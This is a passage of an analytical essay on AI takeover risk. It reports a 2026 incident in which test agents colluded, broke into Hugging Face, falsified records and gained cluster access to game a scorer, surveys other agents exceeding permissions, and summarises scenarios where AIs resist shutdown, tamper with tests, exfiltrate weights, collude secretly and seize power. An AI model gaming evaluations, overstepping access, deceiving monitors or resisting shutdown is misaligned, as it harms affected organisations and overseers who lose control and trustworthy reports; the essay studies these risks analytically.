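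Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence. The story of Sable takes up one of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The criticism is especially serious for the treacherous turn, because that theory predicts that an AI will behave well until it attacks, so good behaviour can't count against it. Cotra similarly argues that nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to overthrow humanity, so people who disagree about the risk may keep interpreting the same test results in opposite ways.

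Some steps in the argument are easier to test, though. Researchers can check whether AI systems try to work out how people will score them, and whether they knowingly break rules to score better. Events at OpenAI in 2026 provided evidence on both.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

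Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. One of them, Cotra, had written the story of Alex four years earlier. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

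The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer, the program that marked their work, would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

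Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part. Many of them recognised that they were breaking the rules, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in its reasoning, which appears on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

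OpenAI did find and stop the agents, but it took a long time:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first unauthorised message during a training run. Later that month, an internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.
- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity causes an outage. The leaders of the security response don't realise how much the agents have been communicating. They rebuild the affected software, which happens to erase the messages, but agents soon set up a new board.
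- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face. Many stop running early on 12 July, probably because of an unrelated process, and Hugging Face locks out the rest the next day.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **19–21 July:** An alarm at OpenAI goes off, 68 days after the first message. By the end of that day, agents have gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI begins stopping the tests, links its agents to the attack on 20 July and says so publicly a day later.

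Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Control therefore first slipped in May, during training, though the damage to another company came in July.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. Test setup errors make it harder to judge a model's intentions, because the model may treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise. They also show that a developer can be wrong about which systems its agents can reach.

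The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents over 122 runs. All 19 came from 10 runs, about 8 per cent. Some of those runs contained more than one, which suggests that an agent that exceeds its permission once may do so again.

In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

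### Are these early signs of a takeover?

These agents went beyond what they were permitted to do while companies were still training or testing them. No army had given them weapons, and no economy depended on them. This is good evidence that an AI company can lose control of its own agents before anyone else does, but the claim that an AI would try to take power is much stronger.

The July agents were mostly trying to get a better score on a test. They made little effort to keep themselves running, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack and said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also set up the conditions for trouble by reducing the safeguards, asking the agents to exploit software, and giving many of them tasks they couldn't complete.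 A better test would have removed some of these causes.

The agents also did not behave like Bostrom's AI, which would have kept a spotless record. They discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. They did look for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those the investigators examined, contained false entries. But those found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. His example of the most severe cases is a proposed code change with a misleading description.

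This is evidence against the idea that these models were waiting to seize power, but it is weaker evidence about future models. Agents that can falsify records to fool a program could use the same skill to fool people, and more cautious agents might leave no trace for investigators to find.

The incident fits Cotra's account of training much better. The agents reasoned about how the test would score them, then knowingly broke its rules to try to score higher. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have encouraged the model to do the same in July. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during training. The fault was therefore partly in the model, and a better-designed test might not have removed it.

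Some agents also moved away from their original tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group, as U3 and Sable do on a larger scale. An agent's work could outlast its own run. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer one then directed hundreds of others. This is still far from a lasting bid for power, because the agents' shared project lasted days and they had no independent supply of computers once OpenAI and Hugging Face shut them out.

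It is therefore reasonable to read the incidents as early signs of some parts of the takeover scenarios, but the case is weak for other parts. In the incidents, agents broke rules for reward, cooperated with each other and tried to falsify records. None shows an AI hiding a long-term goal from its makers, or anything close to control of an economy or an army.

Whether more training against this behavior would help also depends on which interpretation is right. It should help if the agents had simply learned bad habits, but if Cotra is right about punishment, it could teach later models to avoid getting caught. OpenAI planned more of this training, but it also quarantined the main model and began building more isolated test environments. Those two measures can work whatever a model's aims are, as long as the model can't break through them.

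The evidence has large gaps. Under the agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants later investigations to cover both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

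The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and couldn't read them all themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes in its analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

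## Does it matter whether one developer leads or several compete?

The attack on Hugging Face ended once the two companies had shut OpenAI's agents out of their computers. An AI far ahead of all others would be harder to stop, because nobody would have anything comparable to use against it. If several companies have similar AI, people can use one system to check another, or switch off a faulty one and have a rival's system take over its work. But a misaligned AI could get help from the others.

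### How a small lead could become decisive

A company or country has a decisive strategic advantage if it could dominate all others, even if it chooses not to. A lead of a few months in AI is far too small to provide that today, but it would matter more if AI sped up AI research. If two companies stayed three months apart while AI made research 20 times faster at both, the leader would be ahead by what used to be five years of progress.

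Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress is gradual and spread over many projects. Many people expect this only if one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond the rest. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more, even assuming, as Christiano expected, that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

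Kokotajlo's argument starts with war. He says he is no historian, but he thinks that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of 30 years earlier, the same edge that a 400-point rating lead gives a chess player. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

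The usual reply is that no country got 30 years ahead, because rivals bought, copied and stole new technology, and would have united against a country that pulled away. England tried to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo answered that a company leaks less technology than a whole economy does. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A company with patient investors can hoard its best ideas instead of selling them, while using everything its rivals publish. He also thought a coalition would struggle to pool AI research, because the work depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

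Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a developer's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Published research speeds up both developers and shortens the lead in time.

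As an invented example, suppose a company has 10 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so it is a year behind. AI then raises the rival's gains to 100 ideas a year, mostly from research that both can read. Even if the leader's unshared ideas double to 20, the rival is only about ten weeks behind. The leader would need 100 unshared ideas to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still believed a short lead could be decisive in a fast-moving world. He thought a company might keep such a lead if it did about 30 per cent of the important research from the start. A commenter added that leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough.

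Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead in this way, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism. He usually imagined that AI had already taken over the company. In that case, if the company gained control of the government, the AI would too, without any army changing sides.

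### Speed and concentration in five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a set of five scenarios, each with two endings, from a European think tank. It sorts them by two variables. Progress is fast if AI automates its own research, and gradual if it doesn't. Development is centralised if one actor dominates, and decentralised if several compete. Judging by the stories themselves, the scenarios fit roughly as follows:

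| Scenario | Speed | Who leads | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | Many developers | In one ending, criminals use freely available AI for mass hacking |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five American companies | In one ending, the companies can defy governments |
| Diplomacy | Fast | Several companies, under growing government limits | An AI copies itself out of its company and steals money |
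| Arms race | Fast | An American and a Chinese state project | In one ending, automated forces fight over Taiwan |
| Take-off | Fast | An American and a Chinese company | In one ending, AIs that run most organisations seize power |

None of the five scenarios has a single leader throughout. The companies in Big AI are said to have quietly divided the world market, so they compete less than their number suggests. In Arms race, each country concentrates its own research, but the world still has two rivals. The two variables summarize a more complicated method. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, which give 512 combinations if each is answered yes or no. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), used six uncertainties for its five scenarios.

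Arms race and Take-off show why the number of leading developers doesn't determine whether a scenario is civilian or military. In both, progress is fast and two countries are closely matched. In Arms race, the American president secretly brings the three leading companies into one project, and both governments use the resulting technology in their armed forces. When China invades Taiwan in the "Hot war" ending, retaliatory strikes launch within seconds and with little human oversight. But people still make some of the biggest decisions, including China's decision to strike American data centres. The ending describes a flash war more clearly than a lasting loss of control.

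In Take-off, the companies sell their AI to everyone. By 2030 it runs whole organisations, and the people nominally in charge approve its recommendations because it is nearly always right. In the "Loss of control" ending, bird-sized drones kill dozens of political and business leaders in one day in 2032, and the leaders' successors all want more robots. The economy already depended on the AIs when they gained access to military systems.

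Scenarios with one leader can also begin in either a civilian or a military setting. Bostrom's AI comes from a research group, while Turchin and Denkenberger's most dangerous project belongs to a military. Among scenarios with many AI systems, Christiano's Part II begins in civilian life, while a flash war begins between armies. The setting depends more on who uses the AI first, and for what, than on how many developers there are.

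### What if OpenBrain had close rivals?

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. In the original slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", which Kokotajlo admits was a flaw. The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government reacts somewhat more competently.

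Competition makes the companies release powerful models sooner. NeuroMorph's model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals, and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four patients die, and the logs show that the model had identified the risk of an overdose. The public is furious, the government tightens its oversight, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent. A reader of the scenario doubted that four deaths would have this effect and guessed that it would take about 10,000.

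OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4, as it does in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 expects the company to discover its aims, so it uses its role in much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent asks its own AI, Deep-1, to study the copy, but Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two systems secretly begin working together.

After a leak about Agent-4, the White House orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's model, to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the president has it shut down anyway. China also stops using it. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world, and in November it publishes its weights online. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

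More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start to use Agent-4. It secretly helps criminal groups, which makes governments more eager for its help against crime. As the threat of war grows, many of these governments put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles. Where they don't, it hacks military software.

Even so, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre brings the great powers close to war, but the American response is restrained. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps Earth and the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

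The White House agrees. A public treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power until new chips are ready. The new chips run Consensus-1, an AI that enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. Humanity survives and prospers, but permanently loses three quarters of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the treaty but not the secret deal. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese leadership and other authoritarian governments, which realise too late that the two AIs have betrayed them.

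Close competition makes Agent-4 easier to shut down in this story, because the White House has Elara-3, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has no other model as good. But the shutdown fails because of rivalry between countries. Governments that fear American dominance have a reason to host Agent-4, and they also give it much of its physical force.

The ending depends heavily on Elara-3 being aligned, and the scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo thinks events unfold a little too quickly and optimistically, though he says similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. The author also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out.

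### Why a slow takeover may involve several AIs

If AI improves slowly, other developers have time to build similar systems before any one of them can win alone. A power-seeking AI then has to defeat its rivals or make a deal with them. In comments on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo compared the result to a coup, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and take over from humans.

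Each member of such a coalition would be tempted to cheat once it was strong enough. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can win without the other. They can't rely on Elara-3 needing them, since it will soon be far more capable than they are, so all three need an enforcer they trust. The AI Futures Project compares this to people who accept a government because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. In Take-off, AIs with conflicting goals similarly build a joint successor called Descendent. A few of them care about people, so Descendent leaves humans some protected zones about the size of North America.

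An aligned AI would not necessarily win a contest like this. Its good intentions are real, which helps when it has to prove them, and people may give it more computing power. But it has to ask permission and obey the law, while a misaligned AI can act at once and concentrate on areas where attack is easier than defence, perhaps including biological weapons.

The race ending of *AI 2027*, the January scenario and Take-off all include a successor that several AIs design together. The scenarios are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The January scenario takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and the Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their advice. AIs might instead fail to agree. If they distrusted each other, people might learn about one system's plans from another, or might be caught in a war between them.

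### How close are the developers now?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

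Seven weeks is less than half of the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive, and far below the one year that the Centre for Future Generations requires for a "clear front-runner". Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an analysis the previous October.

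Several developers were still close to the top in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second, despite scoring four points higher than OpenAI's previous model, and Meta was the third-ranked developer.

The number of changes in the top-scoring model somewhat exaggerates the competition between companies. Sometimes a company seems to have just replaced its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026 and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released between them, scored 156.3. Other differences are too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and its margin of error overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.5 Pro's.

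Close scores also don't rule out one company pulling far ahead later. The rankings mostly compare released models, and a company can keep a better one for its own research. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" once AI greatly sped up their work, which could make a company appear to fall behind even as its lead grew.

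At Agent-4's pace, even a seven-week lead would amount to about seven years of progress. Rivals would reach the same point seven weeks later, so the leader would have to use that time to hold them back, for instance by sabotaging them or gaining influence over the government.

A government could also create a large lead itself. In the January scenario, the president uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which had been behind. He picks the right company, after tests that an AI had tried to distort, so the United States gets an aligned AI.

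## Does competition push companies and armies in the same direction?

When several developers are only weeks apart, each has a strong reason to copy whatever helps the others. Some writers think this pressure could take control away from people whatever any one company or government decides, and they apply the argument to both markets and wars. It fits companies better than armies, because a company can learn within months whether a new way of working works, while an army may have to wait for a war to find out.

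### Critch's production web

The slower stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describe a network of automated companies that Critch calls the "production web". Whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, the companies end up trading mostly with each other. For a long time nobody has a clear case for stopping them, because they sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

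By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are harmful, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. It may be easier to keep one person out of the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI leaves its rivals under the same pressure to automate. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure as well as make each AI safe, but says more work is needed to establish how much competition is tolerable. In a comment,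 tkgilbert adds that the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulators or unions, explains more than the choices of particular firms.

Critch also tells faster stories, including a flash war in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, people who read the warnings have public orders to retaliate. In both, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Critch attributes this partly to the policy of answering major threats with major threats, which is the same in both versions.

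In the fast economic story, a company releases free software that bargains by itself in a new digital currency. Developers use it to build organisations that run without people, and by day 150 these organisations have deals with almost every major company. After a year, robots are building 100,000 free homes a day. In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Governments are slow to respond because the organisations seem to be doing good. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

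The claim that the process matters more than the agents is too strong for the flash war. Who is on duty can matter, as Petrov showed in 1983 when he refused to trust a false warning. Critch's version with people in the loop ends badly because those people do as they are told.

In the economic stories too, competition can explain why companies remove people from the work, but for everyone to die, something must also be wrong with what the companies pursue. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, and still spend the proceeds on things they want, such as clean water. Critch's companies don't do this because training has given their AI systems opaque objectives that differ from what people want.

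### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains how competition might produce such objectives. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. AI systems will differ because a bank, an army and a hospital want different things from them.
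- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs and data, and companies copy their rivals.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Users adopt more copies of an AI that works well.

Hendrycks argues that the AI systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught, the second AI has more options and will sometimes earn more. If a company uses two AI systems and can easily switch off only one of them, it will probably switch off that one when it needs to save money.

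Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games and can learn other games too, but its reasoning is much harder to inspect. The comparison shows that developers will give up some understanding in exchange for ability. It is weak evidence that selfish AI will spread, because neither program harmed its users to benefit itself.

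Developers also choose which models to keep. OpenAI selected against misbehaviour when it quarantined the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But developers can select only against misbehaviour they can see, so this may also favour models that hide it, as Christiano and Cotra feared.

### How fast could delegating firms take over?

Suppose firms that delegate heavily to AI start with 5 per cent of a market, and in each period they grow 10 per cent more than the rest. Their odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, start at 5/95 and multiply by 1.1 each time:

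odds after *t* periods = (5/95) × 1.1^*t*

The shares are equal when the odds reach 1. This takes ln 19 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 31 periods.

| Periods | Delegating firms' share | Time, if a period is a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Start |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 26% | 5 years |
| 31 | 50% | Nearly 8 years |
| 62 | 95% | 15.5 years |

The share rises by only about half a percentage point in the first period, compared with 2.4 points once the two groups are equal. Selection works fastest when both kinds of firm are common, so a market could look stable for years before it changes quickly.

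The 10 per cent figure is illustrative and generous, since it compounds to 46 per cent a year. Most companies in McKinsey's August survey reported that AI had no effect on their earnings. If the advantage were 2 per cent a quarter, delegating firms would need 37 years to reach half the market.

Firms are nevertheless taking up AI much faster than that. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in 11 months, so the odds that a firm uses AI grew by about 13 per cent a quarter. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so a firm that already uses AI doesn't raise the share by growing. Most of the rise almost certainly came from firms that decided to start using it. Companies, too, change mainly by imitation and planning, and their decisions succeed or fail in the market afterwards.

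### What is a period for an army?

Major wars test armies most fully, and the two world wars began 25 years apart. At that interval, 31 periods would take 775 years. The comparison is rough, because a war can destroy a badly prepared army at once instead of shrinking it by a few per cent. Still, major wars are too rare for armies to be adopting AI mainly because armies without it have lost. They adopt it because planners expect it to help, or because a rival seems to be adopting it.

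Military planners can delegate too much or too little to autonomous weapons, and they might not discover the mistake for twenty years. For example, an admiral might see a film of a neighbouring country's drone swarm sinking an old ship. The swarm may work only in calm weather against a target that can't shoot back, in which case the navy would delegate too much if it copied the swarm and dismissed gun crews to pay for it. But if the swarm also works in combat, a navy that ignored the film would delegate too little.

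| | Companies | Armies |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Sales and costs, within weeks or months | Exercises in peacetime, combat in war |
| Budgets | Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere | Governments keep paying, even for an army that planned badly |
| Secrecy | Rivals can buy the product and hire the staff | Rivals have to guess from spying and parades |
| Liability | People harmed by a product can often sue | Courts seldom hear claims over harm in combat |
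| Penalty for falling behind | Lost customers, usually bit by bit | Often none in peacetime, but possibly defeat in war |

These differences can slow an army's adoption of new weapons and methods or speed it up. Secure budgets and slow feedback allow an army to keep old methods for decades. Secrecy and the fear of defeat can make it adopt a weapon it hasn't properly tested, and it will seldom face a lawsuit if the weapon fails. War removes much of the delay in feedback. Ukrainian pilots can find out the same day whether terminal guidance helps them hit more trucks, so for them a period may last only weeks.

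AI developers fall somewhere between ordinary companies and armies. They compete for paying customers, but they keep some of their best models private, and some developers fear that a rival could gain a decisive lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, the company complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, much as naval commanders have to plan without knowing what drones a neighbouring country has.

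### Reliability and regulation

Competition also rewards products that work. Hendrycks's own examples include Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, which people abandoned partly because of its reputation for being unstable and insecure, even though Microsoft's monopoly had protected it. In that case the market selected for safety, but users could see the browser crash. They would find it much harder to notice that an AI adviser slightly favoured its own continued use, so the market would do less to remove it.

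Governments can also change which companies succeed. If heavy fines wiped out illegal profits, a company whose AI broke the law whenever it could avoid getting caught would lose much of its advantage. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, and compares AI to markets, which need rules against fraud and monopoly. Critch is more pessimistic about national rules. In his third story, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind.

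Lawsuits offer a remedy after harm occurs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that AI companies should remain liable for carelessness but that liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

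If competition leaves companies no choice, safety promises should weaken when keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic weakened one in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, according to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Critch's argument, because the exception applies when competition is closest.

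The new policy relies more on goals that Anthropic sets for itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a February goal for the company to become at least as good as its outside testers at getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such goals can produce useful work, but Anthropic can revise them, so they restrict it less than a promise to stop would.

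Later in the year, both leading companies slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some training and moved resources to safety. Axios put the length of the pause at two weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep the model off the market for long.

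OpenAI paused training later that month after an agent got past its internet restrictions. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, once the company had added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

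It also halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates to 28 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows its releases. Shelving a model probably costs more than a short pause in training, because the company has already paid to build it and customers can buy a rival's instead.

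On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no single incident prompted the decision and that he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones.

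Six weeks is nearly as long as the median top-scoring model kept its lead, which was seven weeks. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic appears to have gone further than its February policy required. But METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Even if all its work stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

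Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days when it announced the decision, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day. One day's rise is poor evidence of what caution costs, because other news may have moved the price and any lost sales would come later.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can also compete to be careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This is a plausible way for competition to spread caution, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the claim. thezvi objects that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster. He adds that promises by both companies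 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees have not been fully kept.

The pauses count against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down. They are weaker evidence against Critch, whose straggler also stops for a while and then rejoins the group. Critch would look for a change in the whole group's direction, and both companies are now asking for one. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that limit its pace. OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds, so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and it has published its own figures although they are commercially sensitive. Neither company has yet committed to a lasting limit. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development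 by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Armed forces did not slow down when the companies did. Two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon also affects which developers succeed, since it excluded Anthropic for insisting on limits and buys from companies that accept its terms. This favors developers with weaker restrictions, the kind of selection Hendrycks describes, but it did not stop Anthropic from raising $81 billion in November, in the largest stock market flotation on record. Unlike an army, which answers only to its own government, a careful company can win over other customers, recruits and investors.

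## How does coercive power pass to AI in the gradual scenarios?

An obvious objection to the gradual scenarios is that people can take back the economy as long as they command the soldiers and police. Suppose AI runs a country's banks, factories and power grid, and the government decides that this has gone too far. It sends 200 police officers to the main data centres to switch off the machines. If they succeed, people would be back in charge however much of the economy the AI had run, though the country might go without wages or electricity for months.

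A gradual scenario therefore has to explain why this doesn't happen. Published accounts give three explanations and often combine them:

- AI has replaced the soldiers and police as well.
- The people in command depend on AI so heavily, or know so little about what it is doing, that they never give the order.
- They give the order, and the machines ignore it.

Replacing soldiers and police with machines helps AI gain coercive power only if the machines disobey or nobody orders them to act. A minister with 10,000 obedient police robots could take back the economy more easily than one with human officers, who might sympathise with the workers at the data centre.

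### Shulman's complaint about robot armies

In 2019 the researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments under *What failure looks like* that its wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. A Vox article had described the first part of the scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction, and had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman read the scenario as one in which every effective army would be robotic by then, so humanity could not win a conflict with AI even if united.

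Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood the word "influence", since he counted control of the military as a central example of it. He also accepted that robot armies are important to Part II, in which AI systems seek influence and hide that they are doing so. But he expected the failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for humanity to fail than by losing a clean war. He also worried that describing such a war would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only buy time.

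Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that readers need to know this to understand the outcome. Christiano conceded that he had not made the end state clear, but stood by his line that "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored".

In the quiet version of Part II, leaders may panic and respond strongly, but their response depends on the same automated systems and can fail too. For example, if drones ignore a general's order to land, the general might tell the base to cut off their power and then find that AI also runs the power supply and the radios.

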